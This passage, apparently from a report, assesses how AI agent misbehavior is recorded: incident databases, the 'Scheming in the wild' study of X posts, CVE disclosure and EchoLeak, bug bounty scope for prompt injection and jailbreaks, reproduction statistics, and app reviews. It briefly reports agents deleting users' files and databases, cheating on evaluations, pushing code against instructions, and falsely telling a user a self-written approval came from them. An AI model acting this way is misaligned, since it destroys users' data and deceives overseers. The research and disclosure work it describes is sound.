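The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is far larger and relies on software for much of this work. It draws on news data from Event Registry, and in the autumn of 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards. By comparison, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May through July. An AI system writes the OECD monitor's summaries and its explanations of why each event counts as an incident or a hazard, and the site labels both as AI-generated.

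Each record in the monitor covers something in the news, which may be one accident or a study of hundreds. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single record for a study of nearly 700 cases, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is another for more than 300 cases that the same research group collected in July. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would file such a study as an issue unless it identified the separate events.

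The July record also shows the risk of having software judge harm from a news story. The record's AI-generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" and describes the harms as direct and significant. But the group that collected the cases stressed that most had not done significant real-world harm, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

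AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC), an independent public repository, has a broader scope that includes controversies as well as incidents. A system can be controversial without having harmed anyone, so AIAAIC's total is not comparable with a count of harmful events.

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues describe, covers only agents. Its host, Enkrypt AI, sells security products for AI systems. The company calls its records "verified" on its *Agent Incident Registry* page, meaning that someone has fetched at least one source and copied out a sentence confirming the event. Records that rest only on secondary sources are marked medium confidence. The curators quarantine leads they can't verify, keeping them but not counting them. Anyone can send in a source through Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* form and choose to be credited anonymously,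 and the company applies the same rule whoever sent it.

Fetching and quoting a source keeps curators from writing an entry from memory or citing an article that doesn't exist, both real dangers when people use AI tools for research. But it doesn't test whether the quoted sentence is true. If Daniel wrote "The agent deleted our Suppliers folder" in his blog post, a curator could quote him accurately and still not know what happened on the drive. The registry's host also has a commercial reason to want agents to look dangerous, but keeping demonstrations such as EchoLeak separate from realized harm works against that interest.

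METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It relies mostly on reports from people who had access to the system's own records. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found 18 of the cases in its own evaluations. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and behavior. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. In total, developers and other participating companies supplied 26 of the 44 cases, and none came from a user or bystander.

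Cases like these rest on better evidence than Daniel has, because METR or the company could usually read a transcript of what the agent did, though the published details are sometimes sparse. The weakness is the selection of cases. Nearly half came from Anthropic's documents, while a developer that published nothing about its agents would contribute none and might look safer as a result. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report. The list's 44 cases also leave out some of what METR itself saw, since it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only the most interesting.

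METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade how severe each case was, and seven of the cases come from that model's own system card.

### From three million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, think that databases built on news miss most of what users see. Journalists favor stories that are novel, emotional or deadly, and an incident can take months to reach a database. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild* (2026), uses posts by X users instead.

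The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which may be only covert or only misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies, so a counted incident need not involve scheming.

The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each of those with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. 895 posts scored at least 5, and after the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

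| Score | What the rubric requires | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or a plain error, joke or deliberate misuse | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no supporting evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, about something minor, or with some doubts about credibility | 516 |
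| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behavior limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of behavior that would concern a skeptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, with more severe or more clearly strategic behavior | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 |

The rubric combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior. A trivial act can't score 8 however well it is documented, so the score is not a probability that the event happened. About three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, which allows some doubt about credibility. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. Only the agent's attack on Shambaugh scored 8.

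Claude's instructions were to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, assume an ordinary error when in doubt, ignore the poster's tone of alarm, and give a 0 to any post without a transcript, meaning a screenshot of the exchange or a link to it. A study built on transcripts consists mostly of reports from users. Ruth could satisfy the rule with a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. Daniel has never had a conversation with the agent, so even his page showing 340 deletions in four seconds would probably score 0.

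Merging the posts was difficult because similar posts sometimes described different incidents. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about the Meta safety director's deleted emails, and the researchers correctly counted these as one incident. They counted six posts about Claude deleting data as separate incidents because each described a different loss.

The researchers split five posts about Replit into five incidents, even though their notes describe two of the posts as later reports of events already in the group and another as a roundup of several companies' agents. One of the events appears to be the database deletion of July 2025, three months before the study's period began. A few extra incidents hardly matter in a total of 698, but the researchers reviewed only groups of three or more posts this way, so smaller groups may contain similar mistakes.

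### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues name four ways a post could mislead them. The transcript may be fake. The transcript may be genuine, but the poster may exaggerate or lie about the context. The agent may have made an ordinary mistake that looks like scheming. Or the post may show an experiment rather than normal use.

The researchers handle all four mainly through their instructions to Claude. Claude marks down jokes, scams and promotional posts, which are more likely to contain fakes, and posts that give too little context or allow an innocent explanation. It also flags experiments, which the researchers then leave out.

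These instructions work best against careless fakes. Claude has little reason to reject an invented conversation that is dull, plausible, and posted without a joke or an advertisement. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact posters or ask developers for records. They accept that some inauthentic posts may remain, and suggest contacting the poster when the use of the data requires more certainty.

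Even a post that is entirely true may describe an ordinary mistake. In one of the study's cases, Google's Antigravity coding agent misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive. A misunderstanding explains the loss at least as well as a hidden goal does. The researchers say the same of most of the severe harms they found.

An authentic transcript can also mislead readers about what the user approved. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving a deployment, acted on it, and then told the user that the message had come from them. Anyone shown only that part of the conversation would think the user had given permission.

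### What the 52-post check measured

To choose a model for the scoring, the researchers picked 52 posts, some with examples of the behavior they were looking for and some without. Two experts scored each post using the rubric. The researchers averaged the two scores, unless the scores were more than two points apart, in which case the experts discussed the post. Nine models then scored the same posts three times each.

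The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 3 against a 6 counts nine times as heavily as a 4 against a 5. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models, with 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and was also the most consistent across runs.

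Claude judged the posts about as well as another expert would have. Averaging two experts' scores cancels some of their errors, so the average is easier to agree with than either expert alone. If the experts' errors were independent, a third expert exactly as good as they were would be expected to reach about 0.76 against their average. A little of Claude's lead over the other models may be luck, since the researchers chose the best of nine on a small sample.

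Agreement on a score also doesn't show that the event happened. The experts and Claude saw the same post and image, and nobody examined the poster's computer. A good forgery would get a high score from all of them, so they could agree perfectly even if every screenshot in the sample were fake.

Only about one in 200 of the posts that reached Claude scored 5 or more, so even a very low error rate could produce many false incidents. If Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the posts that deserved less than 5, they would make up about 365 of the 895 posts that passed, or 41%. A check on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. A scorer that made no mistakes on 52 posts could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%, and ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 posts that deserved less than 5, all scored without error. Claude's real error rate may be much lower, but the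 check doesn't establish that.

### The comparison with drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their data by comparing it with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, can't be sure that each report is right, but it can learn from analyzing the reports together.

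This is a good defense against random error. Drug regulators often look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a drug has 2,000 reports and 5% of them mention liver trouble, compared with 1% for other drugs, a ratio of five to one. If 40% of all reports were replaced by worthless ones that mention liver trouble 1% of the time, whichever drug they concern, the drug's share would fall to 3.4% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%). The signal would be weaker but still visible, at more than three to one.

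The method fails when the errors are biased in the same direction. Suppose the drug has no effect on the liver, and only 20 of its 2,000 reports mention liver trouble. A newspaper then suggests a link, and 80 worried patients report liver trouble. The share of reports that mention it rises to 4.8%, almost the same as for the drug that really was harmful.

Counts based on posts on X are open to this kind of error. The researchers can merge 112 posts about one director's emails, but they can't correct for people who read that story, looked more closely at their own agents and posted what they found. Many of those new posts may be accurate, but they would raise the count even if agents' behavior hadn't changed.

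Regulators can also follow up in ways the researchers can't, by comparing reports with the number of prescriptions, consulting medical records and commissioning studies. For agents, developers hold the nearest equivalents to the prescription and medical records. A medicine's formula also rarely changes without notice, whereas Atherton and McGregor warn that an AI product may change substantially while keeping its name.

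How much the comparison helps depends on how the posts are used. The posts are well suited to showing that a behavior occurs at all outside the laboratory. If 20 unrelated people report the same behavior and each report has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is about 99%. That calculation doesn't hold if all 20 people made the same mistake, such as taking a confused agent's behavior to be deliberate.

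The posts are also useful for suggesting experiments, since a false lead wastes only some effort. But the researchers also propose using "representative individual credible incidents" to inform policy. The comparison with Yellow Card can't support that use, because it assumes that individual reports may be wrong. An official who wants to cite one deleted database in a speech needs evidence about that particular incident.

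### When a rising count means more misbehavior

Incident counts attract attention mainly when they go up. The size of a count like this one depends on four quantities multiplied together:

counted incidents = uses of agents × misbehavior per use × share of cases that people post × share of posts that researchers accept

A rise in any of the four raises the count. Between the first and last months of the study, the number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screen grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by only 1.3, so more talk about AI doesn't explain the whole rise. The rest of the rise came from the share of screened posts that became incidents, which nearly tripled from 0.21% to 0.61%. Statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't identify the cause.

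The count may have grown because people were using agents more. OpenClaw and several more agentic models came out during those five months. If the number of agent sessions tripled and the share of affected users who posted a usable screenshot rose from 1% to 1.63%, the count would grow 4.9 times with no change in how agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changed reporting could explain the growth. They write that to measure how prone agents are to misbehave, they would need to know how many interactions passed without trouble.

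In that example, agents would still have misbehaved for three times as many people. A regulator worried about total harm should care about that increase, whatever the rate per session. But someone deciding whether a new model is safer than the last one needs the rate, which would not have changed.

The center now runs the project continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported the observatory's figures of 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, a rise of 94%. However, July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study, and June's average was about half that. In the 30 days to August 7, the average reached 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

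It seems unlikely that agents misbehaved half as often in June as in March and then more often again. Perhaps people on X were talking about something else. Eastern Eye notes that software developers wrote most of the posts behind this year's cases, so a change in what developers talk about could change the total. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by August 9. Eastern Eye and IT之家 both present that as roughly the total for 2026, although IT之家's article can also be read as giving a running total that includes late 2025.

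The observatory also classifies a growing share of its incidents as higher severity because of the deception or misalignment involved. This is better evidence of a change in behavior than the total number of incidents, since more users alone would not change the share. But the share could also grow if users have become bored with minor disobedience and now post only the startling cases.

Editors can change a count of incidents by changing how they label entries. Version 2 of the AI Incident Database's guide expanded the vocabulary for agents, and editors don't have to research the systems behind every old entry. The number of entries with the agent tag could therefore rise partly because the tagging changed. Measuring incidents as a share of something else doesn't always solve this problem. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a wave of product launches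 would also lower that share, however agents behaved.

The gap between databases partly reflects their inclusion rules. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database and concluded that such databases under-represent scheming. The editors had surely never heard of some of the missing incidents. Others would not have qualified, because the database requires harm or near harm, while the study counts an agent that pushes code against instructions even if no harm results.

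A rising count is good evidence that agents are misbehaving more often per use if the other three quantities have stayed still or someone has measured them. A developer could divide confirmed incidents by the number of sessions, using the same detection method before and after a change. An outsider's nearest substitute is a sudden rise in reports about one product just after an update, with no similar rise for its rivals. User numbers rarely grow fast enough to explain such a rise, but extra attention might, because people test a new version harder and share what they find. An outsider would therefore still need the developer's session data to be confident.

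## CVE-style disclosure and reports that can be reproduced

Nobody can reproduce what happened on the Sunday Daniel's folder disappeared. But suppose he keeps investigating and finds that anyone can make the agent delete a folder by putting a certain kind of document on the shared drive. He sends the developer the steps, and an engineer follows them on a drive set up for testing. If a folder disappears, the engineer can confirm the report without knowing who Daniel is, what he wants or whether he has been right before.

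Daniel's first report described an incident, and this one describes a vulnerability. Software companies usually handle vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure. The reporter tells the company privately, and the public learns about the problem later, often with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system attached.

### From a private message to a public record

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and four other agencies, sets out the usual steps. The reporter first writes to the company under its published policy. The policy should be open to people of any nationality or age and should state the minimum a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the attack works). CISA suggests companies consider accepting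 anonymous reports. It also advises them to keep vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook or accidentally disclose them.

The company acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, and then triages it by trying to confirm the problem and judging the risk to users. If the problem needs a fix, the company develops one and, as CISA recommends, shares it with the reporter, who can repeat the original steps to check that the problem no longer occurs.

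The next step is to get a CVE number from a numbering authority, an organization that the CVE Program has authorized to assign numbers and publish records. According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), there are nearly 500 of these authorities. They include software companies, open-source projects and national security teams. Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority should assign a number if it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, if someone has disclosed the vulnerability publicly or is expected to, and if the product falls within the authority's scope. It may not refuse just because the product uses AI.

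The company and the reporter usually agree on a publication date. A long wait isn't necessarily safer, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Once the numbering authority makes the CVE number public, it has 72 hours to publish a record that identifies at least one affected product.

The rules don't explicitly require anyone to reproduce the problem, and a careful reading of source code might count as reasonable evidence. But a demonstration that works on the recipient's own machine is hard to dispute, and a stranger can supply one. Whether the steps work matters more than how well known the reporter is, although HackerOne, which hosts many reporting programs, also keeps a reputation score for each reporter.

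Recipients may not have time to reproduce every report. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting some reports through its open-source program after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

### When the company says no

The numbering authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a CVE number, and that authority is often the company that made the product. If Daniel's developer is a numbering authority, it decides whether its own agent has a vulnerability, and it may prefer not to publicize one.

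If a vulnerability is already public and the company refuses to number it, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the program requires a "Root" (an organization that oversees a group of numbering authorities) to decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must have another authority number it within a further 72 hours. If the vulnerability is still private and the company denies that it exists, the reporter has to use the dispute process, which is slower on paper.

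Under an older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a numbering authority had five business days to decide a dispute after acknowledging it, with extensions if necessary. An appeal beyond the authority can take much longer. The daniel.haxx.se post *a CVE dispute*, by the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes one such appeal. In late 2025 someone reported a bug in how curl checks a website's security certificate. The maintainers fixed it on December 8 and added tests to keep it from coming back, but refused to give it a CVE number because exploiting it required a malformed web address and several other unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization at the top of curl's branch of the program. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June 2026, and agreed with them on June 24.

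The reporter had therefore found a real bug, which the maintainers had confirmed and fixed, but it still wasn't a vulnerability. Reproducing the bug established what the software did, but not whether the behavior was dangerous enough to count. Curl's maintainer argues that a needless CVE number creates work for security teams all over the world, since curl runs in around 30 billion installations and each new record sends those teams to check theirs. He also values being a numbering authority because it keeps outsiders from registering bogus vulnerabilities in curl.

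Other companies have lost such arguments. CVE Board minutes describe a dispute between a company and another numbering authority, which was acting for a researcher. The dispute ended with the researcher's side publishing a record.

A numbering authority can also reject a record after publishing it, for example because no vulnerability exists or because two records describe the same one. It must explain why. The record can instead stay up with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. In January 2026 runZero counted about 40,500 records with 2025 numbers, of which the authorities had rejected 1,648. Of the rejected records, 1,545 had never been published, 85 were rejected after publication, and 18 were rejected after a dispute. Another 120 records still had the "disputed" tag.

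Those figures suggest that few published records are wrong. But runZero also considers that disputing a record may be so laborious that most people don't bother, and curl's four-and-a-half-month case gives that explanation some support. The count also excludes reports that never got a number, like the one about curl.

### EchoLeak from January to June

The disclosure of EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed these steps fairly closely. Researchers at Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). A copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on April 9, so it had presumably taken the report seriously by then. Microsoft finished the fix in May and published the record on June 11, five months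 after the first contact. Aim Labs published its findings the same day.

Microsoft made the product, assigned the number and wrote the record's one-sentence description. Its multiple roles are less of a concern here because it was confirming a flaw in its own product, which companies rarely do without good reason. The CVE rules reflect this. Under them, other numbering authorities should agree when a company determines that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no similar rule for a company's denial.

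Outsiders can no longer repeat the attack on Copilot, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the fix replaced the vulnerable version for everyone. With installed software, a skeptic could find an old copy and try the attack, but here the public record has only a dash in place of a version number. A skeptic has to rely on Aim Labs' account and Microsoft's admission. Together these are good evidence, since Microsoft had little reason to agree unless the flaw was real.

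Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That claim deserves more caution, because it suited Microsoft and outsiders couldn't examine Copilot's traffic. CISA's entry in the record also lists no exploitation, but CISA probably couldn't see the traffic either.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. Microsoft scored the flaw in its own product 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the standard severity scale. The database scored it 7.5, or "high". Both used the same version of the scale, but Microsoft judged that an attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that it could do neither.

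A CVE number doesn't guarantee that a vulnerability exists. If a numbering authority can't clearly decide whether one does after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

### A flaw report for AI

*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind this system. It proposes a standard flaw report, broad disclosure programs with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors include security experts, lawyers and machine-learning researchers.

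The proposed report resembles a good vulnerability report in most respects. In Longpre and Appel's summary, the reporter identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. Reports about a model's outputs would also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Without them, a researcher could try a prompt 50 times and accurately report the one alarming answer, but readers may assume that the system answers that way every time.

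A legal "safe harbor" is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Researchers need one because a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which careful testing can involve.

A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports on, since the same flaw often turns up in several developers' models. CVE numbering doesn't group these cases, because products that share no code should get separate numbers even if they are vulnerable for similar reasons. FLARE-AI now does some of the routing, but nobody runs it as a center that negotiates publication dates.

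Developers have made the most progress on disclosure programs, at least formally. Google launched a dedicated AI program in October 2025, and OpenAI opened one in March 2026 for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.

Safe harbor has progressed less. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 promises not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides whether they have. Longpre and Appel would let a developer pursue a researcher only if it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules. Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The promise covers vulnerability research under that policy, so it's unclear how far it protects someone who tests how a model behaves.

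A developer can't promise researchers that other companies won't sue them, which matters for agents because they use other companies' services. CISA's sample wording addresses part of this problem. The company that authorized the research commits to making its authorization known if a third party sues a researcher who followed the policy.

### What three developers accept

The programs differ most over misbehavior that involves no attacker. OpenAI (2026) announced rules that cover three kinds of agent behavior: hijacking by an attacker's text, disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and any other potentially harmful action if the reporter can show "plausible and material harm". Two Google executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), announced Google's rules in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt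 injection (hiding instructions in text that the AI will read) as out of scope, but the exclusion seems to cover only attacks that affect content, because Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack.

| | OpenAI's safety program | Anthropic's public program | Google's AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent problems accepted | Hijacking, mass disallowed actions on OpenAI's site, other materially harmful actions | Flaws in code and infrastructure, including ways around Claude Code's permission prompts | Security and abuse problems, including most prompt attacks |
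| Evidence required | Hijacking must work at least 50% of the time | Working proof of concept, with steps Anthropic can repeat | No success rate in the announcement |
| Excluded | Jailbreaks | Model content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and harmful content |
| Where excluded reports go | Occasional private programs | A separate email address | The product's feedback button |

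A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. All three developers exclude jailbreaks from these programs, though they want at least some of them reported through other channels.

If OpenAI had built the agent that deleted Daniel's folder, his original complaint might fit the category for other harmful actions. Anthropic would probably treat it as a model behavior issue and direct him to the email address, where it still asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Google prefers the feedback button for safety concerns about content because the button also records the model's version and the user's context. Daniel couldn't supply those details himself, but he can't use the button because he is a bystander.

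A problem may also be out of scope because of what the user agreed to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers whoever turned the mode on responsible for this. Similarly, under the CVE rules, a well-documented setting that an authorized user has changed from its default should not count as a vulnerability. A developer therefore needs to know what Ruth enabled to decide whether the deletion falls within the scope of its program.

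Developers have good reason to insist on a demonstration before they pay. OpenAI's top reward is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are theoretical or mistaken. It pays only the first person to report a given problem, and only if it can fully reproduce the report. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google's Android program is similarly giving some flaws less attention unless the reporter has concrete proof that they can be exploited on Google's devices.

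### What carries over to misbehavior

The CVE system works well for agents when an attacker is involved. Pustozerova and colleagues list EchoLeak and three other vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, including one in GitHub Copilot and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In each case, a researcher could report a weakness and a company could check it.

The CVE system doesn't suit misbehavior without an attacker well, because an agent that deletes files through its own misunderstanding may have no weakness that anyone could exploit. The CVE rules also say that getting past an "inherently imperfect" safeguard should not usually count as a vulnerability, which may rule out many ways of talking an agent out of its instructions. Under the rules, a product never made publicly available should not get a CVE number, so a bank's internal agent would be left out.

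Even if the engineer makes the agent delete a test folder, the developer learns only that the agent can delete a folder in that way. That doesn't settle the question in Daniel's first report, because Ruth or a synchronization program could still have deleted Suppliers. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish reproducing an incident from forensics, which means working out from the remaining evidence what happened on the day. A developer may need only a reproduction to fix a flaw, but Daniel needs forensics if he wants compensation.

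### When misbehavior happens by chance

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but an agent may not, because its model typically chooses words partly at random and an early choice can change every later step.

If the agent deletes a folder without permission in 2% of runs, an engineer who tries Daniel's scenario in 50 independent runs has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no unauthorized deletions, even though the flaw is real.

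To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, the engineer needs enough runs, n, that 0.98^n is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.98 gives 148.3, so the engineer needs 149 runs, and would need far more if the behavior were rarer.

| How often the agent misbehaves | Chance that 50 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
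| 50% | Practically zero | 5 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 29,956 |

The first row shows why a threshold like OpenAI's is convenient. If a hijacking works half the time, a reviewer will almost certainly see it within a few attempts. Confirming that it works at least half the time is harder. An attack with a success rate of exactly 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, so a reviewer who stopped at ten could easily reject it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts the rate should be measured over.

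The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people would succeed with about 100.

Ordinary misbehavior adds up in the same way. If people run an agent 100,000 times a day and it wrongly deletes a folder in 0.01% of runs, about ten people a day lose a folder. An engineer would need about 30,000 test runs to have a good chance of seeing this happen even once. Users together run the agent far more often than the developer's staff can, so the developer may hear about a rare flaw from several strangers before its staff see it.

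### What a failed reproduction shows

All these figures assume that the test recreates the conditions in which the agent misbehaved. The developer may have updated the model since that Sunday. The agent may have saved new notes to its memory, perhaps including Ruth's angry message on Monday. If it read a web page while deciding what to delete, that page may have changed since. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data and other agents as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during the developer's testing.

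Extra runs don't make up for a test that fails to recreate the right conditions. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a flaw that appears in 2% of runs under those conditions. If the test recreates them, 149 clean runs should lower that estimate to about 5%. If there is an even chance that the test leaves out something the flaw depends on, such as a long conversation beforehand, the same 149 runs should lower it only to about 34%. Even a million clean runs would lower it no further than 33%.

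A failed reproduction mainly puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to misbehave under the test conditions. Fifty clean runs make a rate above about 6% unlikely, and 149 make a rate above 2% unlikely. Neither result shows that the agent left Daniel's folder alone. With enough users, even a one-in-10,000 failure will happen to someone, possibly Daniel.

How much a failure to reproduce a problem counts against a reporter depends on what the reporter claimed. If a researcher writes that an attack works every time, and an engineer using the same version and inputs sees it fail even once, that contradicts the claim. If a reporter writes that something went wrong once, both the reporter and the developer should expect a rerun to show no problem. Marking the report as false on that basis would be unfair, though a developer might reasonably put it behind others that its staff can act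 on.

A successful reproduction shows that the flaw exists, even after many failed attempts. If the agent wrongly deletes a test folder in only one of 10,000 runs, and nothing else could have deleted it, the developer knows that the agent has the flaw.

A developer that can't reproduce Daniel's report could still tell him how many runs its engineer made, with which version of the agent, and which of Sunday's conditions the test recreated. Daniel could show the reply to Ruth, who might notice that the engineer started each test with a fresh conversation, whereas she had been giving the agent instructions since Friday.

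## What app store reviews and abuse reports can establish

Daniel could also give the agent's app one star, or press a "report" button and pick a reason from a list. Neither gives an engineer anything to test, but both take about a minute, and far more people know about them than about incident databases or vulnerability programs.

A review is one customer's opinion, which a store publishes and averages with others. An abuse report is a request that a platform act against something on its service. People use both to say that an agent misbehaved, but stores collect reviews to help shoppers choose an app, and moderators use abuse reports to decide whether a post breaks the rules.

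Neither task requires anyone to work out what the agent did. A store will publish a review like "it deleted our folder" without asking which folder, on what day or on whose instructions. A moderator needs evidence to look at, and an agent's misbehavior often leaves nothing to examine. The attack on Shambaugh was a page that any moderator could read, but Daniel's complaint is about a folder that is no longer there.

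### What the app stores check

Apple's App Store and Google Play accept reviews only from account holders who have downloaded the app. Ruth qualifies if she runs the agent from her phone. Daniel would have to install an app he doesn't want, and he can't review the agent if it runs only in a browser or on a server.

The download requirement makes reviewing slightly harder for people who have never used the app. But a download doesn't show that the reviewer ever opened it, and the store doesn't ask for a screenshot, a date or the version of the underlying model.

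Apple averages an app's ratings separately for each country or region and lets the developer reset the average when it releases a new version, though the written reviews stay. Google gives recent ratings more weight and shows different averages in different countries and on different kinds of device. Both methods help shoppers learn how the app works today, but they make the average a poor record of what an agent did months earlier.

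Average ratings also hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent's app with 200,000 ratings averaging 4.6 stars destroys files belonging to 200 people, and each of them leaves a one-star rating. A simple average falls to 4.596, which the store still shows as 4.6. Google's weighting would make the drop larger for a while, but 200 one-star ratings from people annoyed by a price rise would have the same effect.

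A developer can reply publicly to a review on either store, or ask the store to remove one that breaks its rules, such as spam or abuse. The store then judges the review's text and the account behind it. Neither store has a procedure for deciding whether the agent deleted the folder, so either may remove a true review for foul language and leave up a false but polite one.

### What researchers find in reviews

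Developers can learn little from one bad review, but a million reviews might show which problems are most common. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) analyzes 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps. The researchers filtered out reviews with no useful content and used a language model, given five examples, to sort the rest by topic. People then checked 4,353 reviews by hand and found the model's work accurate 91% of the time.

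That is the best-documented error rate among these studies, but the topics are broad, such as how well the AI performs and whether users feel an emotional connection to it. The rate also measures only how accurately the model sorts reviews, not whether the reviews are true. The model could file an invented story about an app emptying a bank account under the right topic.

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) covers the products most people have heard of, with 54,748 reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity from both stores. It notes that store reviews capture ordinary users who would be unlikely to take part in a formal study. This is an advantage over the posts on X in the London researchers' study, many of which came from software developers, but store reviews still leave out bystanders.

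For agents, the most useful question about reviews might be whether they reveal what an app was allowed to do. In *Analysing User Reviews to Identify User Concerns Around Permissions in AI Apps*, Shah, Ullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort reviews into permission-related categories with 82% accuracy. To avoid labeling thousands of reviews by hand, they had an AI system write sample complaints and used these to find similar ones by real people. They found that users' concerns grouped by how they felt about the app rather than by the permission it had requested. A reviewer who is furious that an assistant "has access to everything" may not say whether it had access to files, contacts or payments, which an investigator would need to know.

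The study closest to a search for harm is *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines reviews of the companion chatbot Replika. From 35,105 negative reviews on Google Play, its researchers selected 800, about 2%, that were relevant to sexual harassment by the chatbot. We can't use that percentage to estimate the share of users affected, because most users never write a review and the researchers excluded reviews from satisfied users.

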